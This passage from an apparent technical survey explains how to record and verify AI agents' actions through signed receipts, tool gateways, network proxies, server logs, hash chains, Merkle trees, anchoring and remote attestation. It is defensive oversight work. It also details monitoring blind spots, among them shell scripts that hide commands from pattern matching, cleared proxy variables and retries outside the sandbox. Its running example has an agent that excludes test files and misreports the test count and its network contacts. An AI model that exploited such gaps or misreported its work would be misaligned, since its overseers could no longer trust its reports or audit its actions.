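The simplest kind of receipt comes from the agent's *runtime*, the software that carries out its tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that issues a receipt for each call, containing the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts, and the time. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so a model that falsely claims to have searched a mailbox cannot produce a valid receipt. Whoever controls the runtime can produce one, however, so these receipts don't protect against the operator. As in Aegis, the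 printed formula for the signature omits some fields. Here it omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu states that changing the number would invalidate the signature. An auditor would need the original output to check either field.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. The agent presents a token containing the public encryption key of its *owner*, the person or company it acts for. The service performs or refuses the action, then writes a receipt with the type of action, fingerprints of its input and output, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied". It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token. Neither the agent nor the company that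 runs it holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

| Record | Written by | What it supports | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime receipt | The software that carries out the agent's calls | The runtime called the tool and received this output | Whoever controls the runtime |
| Gateway entry | The gateway | The gateway allowed and forwarded the call, and received this reply | Whoever controls the gateway |
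| Service receipt | The service that received the call | The service received the call and reports that it took effect | The service, or anyone with its signing key |

In the running example, if the connection failed after the gateway had forwarded the change, the gateway's log would contain a request with no result. A service receipt with the status "success" would show that the code-hosting service had accepted the change. But the service issues the receipt itself, and a faulty service could sign one without saving the change. For an important action, an investigator should also check the state of the service, as Ash's owner did when he opened the mailbox.

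Figuera's proposal takes little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Adoption is the larger obstacle. Figuera estimates adoption at zero in 2026 and sees no present reason for services to issue receipts, although regulation or payment systems might supply one. Several existing projects also use the word "receipt", but for gateway entries signed by a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator runs, rather than records issued by the service. These entries may still be useful for other purposes.

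A missing receipt is as ambiguous as any other missing entry, because an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts. The public log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests storing receipts in several independent logs, downloading the whole log, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete.

### One entry for many actions

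In the running example, the agent's shell runs inside the sandbox, and its commands never reach the gateway. Suppose that the operator instead offers the shell as a tool behind the gateway, so as to log everything in one place. The agent builds the project and runs the tests with one command, and the gateway's two records of the call combine into this entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Caller | Coding agent, for the developer |
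| Tool | `run_shell` |
| Arguments | `./build.sh && pytest --ignore=tests/a.py --ignore=tests/b.py --ignore=tests/c.py` |
| Decision | Allow; shell commands permitted in this project |
| Duration | 4 minutes 29 seconds |
| Result | Exit code 0; output ends "180 passed" |

This entry is authentic, and it contradicts the closing message's figure of 214 tests. The excluded files appear only because the agent named them on the command line. The agent could have put the exclusions in the test program's settings file instead, and the entry would then show only `pytest`. The download from the second host is missing because the build script started it and the gateway received only the script's name. The kernel log in the previous section had separate events for the download program, the connection and the new file.

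Pattern matching helps only when the arguments contain the words it looks for. Aegis holds a shell command for human review when the text contains `kubectl delete`, which deletes part of a running system. But if the agent first saved that command in a file called `cleanup.sh`, the gateway would receive only a request to run that file. Other general-purpose tools cause the same problem. One database call can contain a harmless query followed by a command to delete a table, and a tool that runs Python code can do almost anything the machine allows.

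An operator can replace the shell with narrower tools. For example, `run_tests` could take a list of test files and return the counts of passed, failed and excluded tests as separate fields, and `fetch_file` could take an address, so that each download had its own log entry. The log would be much easier to read, but somebody would have to build and maintain the tools, and the agent could no longer improvise when a task needed something unforeseen. Coding agents depend heavily on the shell to be useful, so it is usually more practical to keep it and record the processes it starts. The start and end times that the gateway records for each shell call then show which kernel events to examine.

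### Calls that never reach the gateway

A gateway log doesn't record actions that took another route. Credential injection forces requests to services that require a credential through the gateway, but the second host in the running example let anyone download the file without a password, so the build script did not need to use the gateway. Web searches that the model provider runs on its own servers also bypass it.

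Outsiders cannot access some agents' internal tool calls. Basu notes that a runtime cannot issue receipts for these calls and suggests checking the results instead, for example by refetching every web page the agent cites. This can reveal an invented source, but it cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

Tools that run on the same machine as the agent can also bypass a gateway, because a client can start a local MCP server as an ordinary program and exchange messages with it directly. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* routes calls to these servers through the gateway and requires each server to run in a container. It does not support starting them as bare commands because they would lack the necessary isolation. The container also gives the operator a defined place to record what the tool does after it receives a call.

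The most general remedy is to block every connection from the sandbox except the one to the gateway. In the running example, this would have stopped the download from the second host, but it would also have cut off the package index, which the build needs. If the operator lets traffic to the index out by another route, they have to record it at the network level.

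## Recording at the network proxy

An operator who lets the sandbox reach the package index can send that traffic through a network proxy, which connects on behalf of the programs inside. The proxy can log each destination, whichever tool, script or child process made the request. But it can't log traffic that bypasses it, so programs in the sandbox must have no other route to the network.

### Closing the other routes

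Most programs get a proxy's address from *environment variables*, named settings that a program receives when it starts. `HTTPS_PROXY`, for instance, holds the address of the proxy for encrypted web requests. A program can ignore this variable, and an agent with a shell can clear it before running a command, so these variables cannot guarantee a complete log.

Claude Code's sandbox therefore also removes the direct route. According to Anthropic's documentation, each command on Linux runs in a separate *network namespace*, a private set of network interfaces, with no connection to the machine's own network. The only way out is through a local socket, a channel between processes on one machine, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Tools such as curl and npm read the environment variables and work normally.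 Most database drivers ignore them and fail with an error, which inconveniences the developer but leaves no connection unrecorded.

An agent might still get around the rule by changing the settings behind it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. When a sandboxed command fails, the model can also retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the user's settings, a person or a second model reviews the retry first, or nobody does. An administrator can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox. The sandbox also stops commands from editing Claude Code's settings files, unless the user turns off file isolation. The transitive test described earlier should therefore include every account that can edit the network rules.

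A rule can also fail because of a bug. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one, since patched, in the software beneath this sandbox. If the operator had listed no allowed domains, the software did not properly enforce the network restriction. An operator who meant to block everything could have taken an empty proxy log as confirmation that the block worked. Operators can test for this by trying a direct connection from inside the sandbox to a server they control and checking that nothing arrives.

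### What is visible at each level

When a program loads an encrypted web page through a proxy, it first requests a tunnel from the proxy to a named host. The proxy checks the name against its rules, looks up the host's numeric address and connects. The program and the host then agree on encryption keys through the tunnel, so the proxy passes on data it cannot read. The table compares recording at the proxy with recording at other levels.

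| Level | What the record contains | What it leaves out | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Host names that programs asked about | Whether a connection followed; connections made directly to a numeric address | Lookups for the package index and the second host |
| Addresses and volumes | Numeric addresses, ports, times, amount of data each way | Which of several sites at one address the program used | A few megabytes received from the second host's address |
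| Host name in an encrypted connection | The name that the program gave | The page or file, and everything sent or received | The second host's name |
| Full content, after decryption | Full web address, request method, data in both directions | Anything the program encrypted beforehand; the purpose | The name and contents of the downloaded file |

The program supplies the host name, so the name is weaker evidence than it appears. Large hosting services serve many sites from one entry point, and the site that answers may not be the one named in the request for a tunnel. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowed domains.

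Name lookups may also bypass the proxy, because some tools ignore its settings and query a name server directly. A change in April 2026 to *codex-network-proxy*, the proxy built into OpenAI's Codex, lets such queries leave the macOS sandbox directly if a setting for local connections is on. The sample configuration that OpenAI (2026) published from its own deployment turns that setting on, so a proxy log from a similar setup could lack some lookups. A lookup can carry a small amount of data out, because it contains text that the program chose and can reach an outside server. One fix is to send all lookups to a single name server that keeps a log. When general internet access is off, sandboxes from the network company Cloudflare send their lookups to Cloudflare's own name servers, which could record them.

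### What Claude Code and Codex log

The two products have similar proxies but differ in who can obtain a log. The table describes their published designs in 2026.

| Product | Route for outgoing traffic | Where a network log can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | A local proxy, once the user turns on the sandbox | The operator's own proxy, in place of the built-in one or beyond it |
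| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic's security proxy; a separate one for GitHub | Anthropic |
| Codex on the user's machine | A local proxy, once the user turns on both network access and the proxy | The proxy's events, exported to a collector that the operator chooses |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's proxy; internet access is off by default after setup | OpenAI |

For local sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic tells operators who want to log traffic to run their own proxy on the same machine. This proxy replaces the built-in one and has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's rules don't apply to traffic sent to it. The built-in proxy can instead apply those rules and pass allowed connections to a company proxy elsewhere on the network. This arrangement is better for an independent log because the company proxy is on another machine, under another administrator. But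 it would not record refused connections, since the built-in proxy blocks them.

Codex's network proxy can emit an event each time it applies a rule. The event includes the time, host, port, request method, decision, reason for the decision and source of the rule, and may also identify the conversation. It deliberately omits the full web address, and the published list of fields doesn't include the amount of data. An investigator could establish that a session was allowed to contact a host, but not whether it downloaded or uploaded a file.

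Codex's default settings matter more than the format of its events. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that local Codex runs have no network access unless the user enables it. Enabling it without the proxy gives them unrestricted direct access, and event export is off until someone configures it. Codex sends events in batches and sends the rest when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the last ones. At OpenAI, the exported events include user prompts, tool results and proxy decisions, but only the proxy decisions are recorded at the boundary.

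When an agent runs in the cloud, its developer also runs the proxy. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* states that all outgoing traffic from Codex's cloud sessions passes through a proxy, for security and to prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says customers can limit sessions to listed domains and to request methods meant for reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud sessions have a similar proxy, and customers who want to keep the log themselves can run sessions in a self-hosted environment, where traffic leaves through their own network.

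A proxy can also handle a connection but fail to keep a record of it. The source code of *nono-proxy 0.58.0*, an open-source proxy package, limits the number of events in its audit buffer. When the buffer is full, the program drops the new event and writes a warning. An investigator should check for this warning, just as they would check a kernel recorder's count of lost events.

### Two hosts in the proxy's log

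In the running example, suppose that the operator allows connections to any host not on a list of forbidden ones. A proxy that records fields like those of Codex might log the following:

| Time | Session | Host | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Library upgrade | Package index | 443 | Allow |
| 14:02:13 | Library upgrade | Package index | 443 | Allow |
| 14:03:40 | Library upgrade | Second host | 443 | Allow |

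The agent reported that it had contacted only the package index, and the third entry contradicts this. The investigator should still confirm the connection with the kernel log or a count of the data received, because "Allow" shows permission but not success, as at the tool gateway. The investigator should also check whether the second host belongs to the package index. Python's public index, for example, lists packages at pypi.org and serves files from files.pythonhosted.org, so an honest agent that used only this index would still leave two hosts in the log.

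If the operator had set a stricter rule that allowed only the package index, the third entry would contain "Deny", the download would have failed, and the agent's claim about its contacts would have been true. The model would also have received the host's name, because Claude Code includes the name of a refused host in the command's result. When the download succeeded, the model may never have received that name. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a warning for developers as well. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds the warning to the pull request, the page where people review the proposed change.

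### What decryption reveals and costs

To read encrypted traffic, a proxy has to take the place of the server. The operator creates a certificate authority, which is a signing key with a matching public certificate, and installs the certificate in the sandbox. When a program connects to a host, the proxy presents a certificate for that host signed with the signing key. The program accepts it and encrypts its request for the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, records what it needs and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host.

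In the running example, a decrypting proxy could record the file's name, keep a fingerprint of its contents and show whether the script had uploaded anything. That record could matter a great deal if the project contained trade secrets, because a log of host names cannot distinguish a harmless download from an upload of the whole project to the same host.

But the proxy also receives every password, access token and private message in the traffic, including those of people who never agreed to the recording. A log of this content would be as attractive to thieves as the full logs discussed earlier. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key and can intercept the traffic can also impersonate any website to programs that trust the proxy's certificate. Codex keeps its key in a folder under its own home directory on the user's machine, so the operator must make sure sandboxed commands cannot read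 that folder. The proxy must also check the real server's certificate, since the program no longer can. Programs that accept only particular certificates stop working behind the proxy.

An operator can decrypt traffic and still log very little of it. Codex's optional decryption lets the proxy restrict request methods, but its audit events still omit web addresses. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so the proxy can insert credentials, much like the gateway in the previous section, but it adds no content filtering. A buyer who sees "TLS inspection" in a product description (TLS is the usual encryption for web traffic) should therefore ask which fields the product logs.

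For most coding work, recording only host names is a reasonable compromise. Decryption is easier to justify when an agent handles confidential data or contacts unfamiliar hosts. The operator can still exempt services that carry personal data, and can store fingerprints instead of full contents.

### When an allowed service fetches for the agent

An agent can get material from a host without connecting to that host by asking an allowed service to fetch it. The proxy then records the connection to the service, and the host appears only in the service's own log, if the service keeps one. Decrypting the agent's traffic may reveal what the agent asked for, but not which servers the service contacted.

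Web tools often bypass the proxy. By default, local Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, so reading a search result doesn't connect to the source website. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic for tools connected through MCP travels through Anthropic's servers and isn't checked against the session's list of allowed hosts. On a user's machine, Claude Code's own web-fetch tool runs outside the sandbox, so its requests don't go through the sandbox's proxy.

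Ordinary infrastructure, such as an internal package service that downloads libraries from the public index and stores copies, can have the same effect. An internal package service played a part in the OpenAI incident covered in a later section. Services that host other people's files create a related gap. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes github.com and every name under amazonaws.com, where many unrelated customers store data. A log entry for such a host shows which company's computers the session contacted but not whose files it used.

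To close these gaps, the operator has to record activity at each such service too. For instance, an internal package service can log every outside address it fetches from and the session that made the request, and it can refuse any source except the public index. If the operator cannot obtain logs from an allowed service, the claim "contacted only the package index" can cover direct connections at most.

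### Telling agents apart

If ten sandboxes send their traffic through the same company proxy, outside servers receive all their requests from the proxy's address. The proxy may also be unable to tell the sandboxes apart. Codex's events, for example, use "unknown" when they lack the client's address. To identify each sandbox, the operator can give it its own proxy port or password and have the proxy attach the session's identity to every log entry.

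This still does not identify individual agents within a session. In Claude Code, subagents run in the same process as the main session and use the same sandbox configuration. An investigator who needs to know which agent started a download would have to compare the time of the download with the kernel log and the transcript.

### The receiving server's own log

The second host's owner probably has a record of the download too. Web servers commonly log each request with its time, the sender's address, the file requested, a result code and the size of the reply. In the running example, the entry might show that a company address downloaded an archive of compiled code at 14:03:41. The server needs the file's name to answer the request, so it can log the name, which the proxy could not record without decryption.

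Because someone else holds this record, neither the agent nor its operator can normally edit it, so the operator could not hide the download by deleting the proxy's entry. If the record shows a request from the company's address that is missing from the proxy's log, there may be another route out of the sandbox, although the request could also have come from an employee's browser. An ordinary server log requires no new standard, unlike the signed receipts that Figuera proposes, but it is unsigned and usually doesn't show which agent made the request.

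The server's owner may refuse to share the log, delete it within days, or never have kept one. The owner may also have a reason to falsify it, for instance if the file was malicious. The two clocks may differ, so requests have to be matched by size and order as well as time. Comparison is easiest when the receiving service gives the customer an audit log, as many business services do, or when another team in the same company runs the server.

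An investigator usually learns from the proxy's log which server owners to contact. If traffic bypassed the proxy, the investigator may not know that the server it reached exists, and that server's owner has no reason to report one download among thousands.

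## Proving that the log and the recorder are unaltered

The second host's owner is an outsider, but the company that runs the agent usually keeps the kernel, gateway and proxy logs itself. If it hands them over a month after an incident, it has had a month to change them. Cryptography can show whether a stored log still matches what the recorder wrote, provided an outsider received a small piece of the log in time. A separate technique, *remote attestation*, can show which recorder software a machine loaded.

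### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, the fingerprint mentioned in earlier sections. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

In a *hash chain*, the recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

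h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry with number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on evidence for agent runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents. A later section covers a draft log format for agents that also uses it.

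Suppose the recorder in the running example writes four entries, and somebody later edits the second entry to name the package index instead of the second host. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build script started | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Connection to the second host | b940 | 41aa |
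| 3 | Test program started, three files excluded | 25d3 | 9d07 |
| 4 | Test program ended with code 0 | e8f6 | 1f22 |

A reader checks the log by starting from h_0 and recomputing each hash. The second hash is now 41aa, which does not match the stored b940. If the editor replaces b940 with 41aa, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the recorder computed that entry's hash, 25d3, from b940. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third would also cause a mismatch.

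The hash function is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can edit an entry and rebuild the chain from there onwards, leaving no mismatch. Rebuilding it takes a computer only a moment. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes a framework that chains entries about changes to a model, and says this makes undetected modification "computationally infeasible". That is true only if somebody else holds one of the original hashes to compare with the rebuilt chain.

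Deleting entries from the end of the log takes even less work. If the editor removes the fourth entry and its hash, the first three still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if the session stopped while the tests were running.

### Counters and published heads

The latest hash in a chain is its *head*. To protect the log, the recorder sends the head and the number of the latest entry to an outside party at regular intervals. In the example, an auditor who received "4, e8f6" before the edit can detect both kinds of change, because the rebuilt log gives 1f22 for the fourth entry and the shortened log has no fourth entry. The auditor needs to store only the entry number and a 32-byte hash, and does not need to receive any entries.

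The counter shows how many entries the head covers and can also reveal that entries disappeared between two reports. If somebody deletes the ten newest entries and the recorder then continues, the next entry's number will be ten too high, unless that person can reset the counter. Some security chips therefore include a counter that can only increase.

Whoever controls the machine can still rewrite any entries added since the recorder last sent the head. If the recorder sends it after every 100 entries, that is up to 99 entries.

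Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how to protect a log on a machine that rarely contacts anyone else and that an attacker may take over. Their examples include an electronic wallet and a digital camera. The machine starts with a secret key, A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry's chain value, then replaces the key with its hash:

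A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

The machine deletes the old key immediately. Hash functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 1,000 gets the key for entry 1,001 but cannot work out any earlier key. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements. The trusted machine, which has A_0, can compute every key and discover the deletion when it next receives the log. The machine also ends each log with a closing entry, so a shortened log is recognisable by its missing or invalid ending.

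This would work well against an agent that breaks into its recorder partway through a session, but it offers little protection against the operator, who could keep a copy of A_0 from the start and rewrite the log later.

Schneier and Kelsey also note that no such scheme can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because the attacker then decides what it writes. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, and they mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose. If the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, it can send each entry there as it is written. Most agents run in data centres with such a connection, so for them the evolving key is mainly useful during an outage.

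Recorders can also protect each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension in which two machines exchange the heads of their logs, and each enters the other's head in its own log. Anyone rewriting the proxy's log would then have to rewrite the gateway's log and every other log that holds one of the proxy's heads to avoid leaving a trace. This is worth doing only if different people administer the machines.

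### Merkle trees

To verify just entry 2 of a million in a chain, an auditor who holds the head has to obtain the rest of the chain, at least in hashed form. A *Merkle tree* combines hashes in pairs, so the auditor needs only a few of them.

In the example, the recorder hashes each of the four entries to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Finally, it hashes g and h together to get the *root*, k, which it publishes.

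To prove that the connection to the second host is in the log, the operator gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, a and h. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get g, and combines g and h to get k. If k matches the published root, the entry was in the log when the recorder published the root. The other three entries stay confidential.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an entry's proof. The proof needs 10 hashes in a log of 1,024 entries and about 20 in a log of a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof is about 640 bytes.

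Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) applied this idea to logs that keep growing. They estimated that proving a randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million events might take an 800 MB trace with a classic hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures, which is far more than a single agent's tool calls produce.

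The second kind of proof in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. In the paper's example, an auditor holds the root k for the first four entries and later receives a new root for seven. The operator supplies one more hash, l, which covers entries five to seven. The auditor combines k and l, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. For a million entries, this kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

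The same structure can help operators delete old entries that contain personal data. Crosby and Wallach label the branches of the tree with properties of the entries below them, such as a date or a category. An operator can then delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was removed. The operator of an append-only log with a retention period, like the one described earlier, could use this to show that automatic deletions followed the rule.

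### When the operator keeps two versions

Published roots protect a log only if somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root undetected. Their design therefore assumes at least one honest auditor, and clients pass on each root as soon as they receive it.

They have to pass the roots on because an operator could keep two versions of the log, for example one that contains the connection to the second host and one that omits it. If the customer receives roots only from the first version and the regulator only from the second, each can verify every proof without noticing a problem. They can discover the difference only by comparing roots with each other or by getting them from a source that gives everyone the same root.

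The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which has been running for over a decade. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from an approved authority, but an authority that makes a mistake or loses its keys can issue a certificate for the site to an impostor. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log returns a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse a certificate that lacks one. Site owners can also search the logs for certificates they did not request. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates. Laurie and colleagues still advise treating each log as a trusted third party, because their protocol alone cannot stop a log from giving different versions to different clients.

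*Right to History* proposes the same kind of log for AI agents' actions at the operating system level, and claims to be the first to do so. The data structure transfers easily, but the incentive to log does not, because browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, while a file write takes effect whether or not it is logged. A service could create a similar incentive by refusing calls from agents that don't provide proof of a log entry, but this would cover only actions at that service.

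### Where to publish the root

*Anchoring* means publishing a head or root where the operator cannot change it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an append-only log in the same trust domain, such as one on another of the operator's own systems, can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. The table compares four alternatives, following the comparison in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the system for outside verification mentioned earlier.

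| Where the root goes | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A file signed by the operator, delivered to the other party | The operator's signing key | The operator can sign a second version for somebody else |
| A public transparency log | Whoever runs that log | The log can show different readers different versions |
| A timestamping authority, which signs the root and the time | The authority's key and clock | The operator can have two versions timestamped and later produce only one |
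| A public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Readers must know in advance which account belongs to the recorder |

*NovaFabric* combines two of these. It signs the record of a whole agent session, adds a trusted timestamp, and enters the record in a separate Merkle log for each customer. The signature format comes from tools that software companies use to prove how they built a program. Those tools describe a build as a fixed sequence of steps, which, according to *NovaFabric*, is a poor fit for an agent that branches, retries and changes its plan.

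For most operators, the timestamp or a copy with a regular auditor will be enough. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies' agents have worked together, something has gone wrong, and the companies never agreed on whose records to accept.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these methods in about 1,500 lines of Python and measures what each one contributes. The recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs each one as an event with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the software involved, and the agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposal and the command separately lets an investigator notice if the harness ran something other than what the model proposed. The recorder leaves out reasoning traces,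 partly because they raise privacy concerns and model providers may prohibit logging them.

The recorder chains the events and groups them into *epochs* of, for example, 100. It builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and combines the tree's root, M_t, with the result for the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

A separate component then writes R_t to a public blockchain, which receives no event content. The epochs form their own chain, so deleting a whole epoch leaves a visible gap.

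To test the design, the researchers altered a log of 10,000 synthetic events in four ways, at ten positions each. The table gives the share of alterations that verification detected. Verification raised no false alarms.

| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
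| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Produce a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one edit and one deletion, both of the last event, because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle tree caught both because the recorder had already stored a hash for every event in the epoch.

The figures of 90% and 100% in the first two columns appear to cover only an editor who changes events but leaves the stored hashes alone, since a rebuilt chain would have passed. An operator with full control of the log would also rebuild the hashes and the trees, producing a second version that is consistent with itself. The last row tests this case, and only the copy outside the operator's control made a difference.

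Recording an event took 512 bytes and a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20.3 microseconds for ordinary logging. Preparing the blockchain entry at the end of an epoch took up to about 30 milliseconds, but a production system could do this in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real coding sessions and found a similar pattern. These delays are negligible compared with a model's response time, but they exclude the wait for each entry to reach the disk, which greatly slowed Jing's system.

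Shorter epochs leave fewer recent events open to rewriting but cost more. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves the last 100 seconds exposed. Anchoring 100,000 events at that length would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Epochs of 10 events would cut the exposed period to 10 seconds and raise the costs tenfold. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so real costs would vary with fees.

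The fixed fields also made relevant events easier to find. When the researchers searched ordinary logs for the rule check on a destructive command, only one of the 79 matches was relevant. A search of the corresponding field returned only the relevant event. The scenarios were synthetic and the researchers wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator with a real incident might gain less.

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that, of the five configurations it tested, only anchoring on a blockchain let a neutral party verify a log without an intermediary agreed in advance. But none of the five used a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so the tests did not compare blockchains with these alternatives. Blockchain anchoring also still requires some prior agreement. A verifier has to learn from the operator which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and an operator with two accounts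 could anchor a different version of the log from each, then name the more convenient account after an incident. The other party should therefore have the account in writing before the agents start work. Somebody must also check that the anchors keep arriving, because an operator could delay one to gain time to alter the log.

### Confidential and deleted entries

An anchored hash is useful as proof only if someone can produce the entry it covers. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the full events apart from the chain and encrypts each with its own key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. However, the system derives each event's key from a key for the epoch, so a court that obtained the epoch key could read every event in that epoch.

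This arrangement also lets the operator erase an event's content without breaking the chain. If the event's key is permanently lost, its hash stays in the log but nobody can read the content. Destroying the event's key alone is not enough, because anyone with the epoch key can derive it again, and the published formula allows the epoch key to be regenerated from a single master secret. An operator that wants to erase one customer's data has to plan for this when setting up the keys. Whether such an erasure satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining information reveals.

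*NovaFabric* considers a different tool, the *chameleon hash*, which lets the holder of a special key change an entry without changing its hash. The operator could then remove a name and leave the rest of the entry verifiable. But the same key would let its holder rewrite evidence, so anyone relying on the log would have to trust the key holder.

### Remote attestation

Suppose the operator in the running example had replaced the recorder with a modified version that never logs connections to the second host. The chain would still be valid and the roots would still match, so the auditor would find nothing wrong. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence about the recorder program itself.

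Remote attestation provides a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine has loaded. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the procedure for routers and similar equipment, and it applies equally well to a machine that runs a recorder. The machine contains a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a chip with its own keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only *extend* them:

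r_new = H(r_old || m)

Here m is a *measurement*, the hash of a program or settings file. The formula is the one for the hash chain, with a measurement in place of a log entry. IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022), a draft from the internet's main standards body, calls it a "folding hash function", because it folds any number of measurements into one short value. The procedure has five steps:

1. When the machine starts, a small program in its firmware hashes the boot loader, extends a register with the result and only then runs the boot loader.
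2. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel for the recorder and its settings. The machine also writes each measurement to an event log on its ordinary disk.
3. The *verifier*, a separate machine that belongs to the auditor, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is a *quote*. The machine returns the quote and the event log.
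5. The verifier checks the quote and compares the measurements in the event log with the expected values, which the publisher of the software has signed.

The verifier makes several checks in the last step, and each one excludes a different form of deception.

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid and belongs to this machine's TPM | Somebody altered the quote or took it from another machine |
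| The quote contains the verifier's random number | The machine sent an old quote from before a change |
| The measurements in the event log, folded together, give the signed register values | Somebody altered the event log |
| Each measurement equals an expected value | The machine loaded a different or modified program |
| The answer arrived promptly | The evidence may be out of date |

The kernel measures the recorder before running it, so a modified recorder cannot conceal the change. By the time it could interfere, its hash is already in the register, which only a restart can clear, and a restart begins the measurements again. A modified kernel could measure the recorder falsely, but the boot loader has already measured the kernel. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this as a cascade in which each stage measures the next.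 Nothing measures the first program, so the manufacturer has to protect it by other means, such as by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

The measurements should include the recorder's settings. The proxy in the earlier example has a list of hosts that it leaves out of the log. If the second host were on that list, the program would still be genuine and its hash correct. Fedorkow and colleagues advise measuring configuration as well as code, usually in a separate register, so that updating one does not change the value for the other.

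Attestation also has to be tied to the log, because an operator could show the auditor a machine with a genuine recorder and produce the log on another. The TPM can be set to release a key only while its registers hold particular values. If it protects the recorder's signing key this way, only a machine that started with the genuine recorder can sign the log's heads, and the auditor can match the signature to the attested machine. The recorder must never export the key, and the attestation has to establish that the recorder is a version that doesn't.

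### What attestation leaves open

Fedorkow and colleagues limit their procedure to the software a machine loads at startup. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the recorder an hour later and changes its behaviour in memory, neither the file's hash nor the quote changes. Linux can also measure each program that starts later, but this would not detect the attack, which starts no new program. Continuous memory checks are still at the research stage.

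The expected values also have to come from someone trustworthy. A matching hash proves that the machine loaded the published version of the recorder. If the operator publishes its own recorder, that version might omit entries by design and still pass attestation. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring source code that outsiders can read and compile to the same hash.

Finally, somebody with access to the machine could move its TPM into a counterfeit, and a verifier might not be able to tell the two apart. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore tell owners to protect the equipment physically. That advice makes sense when the threat is an outside thief, but it helps less when the auditor is concerned about the owner.

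### Trusted execution environments

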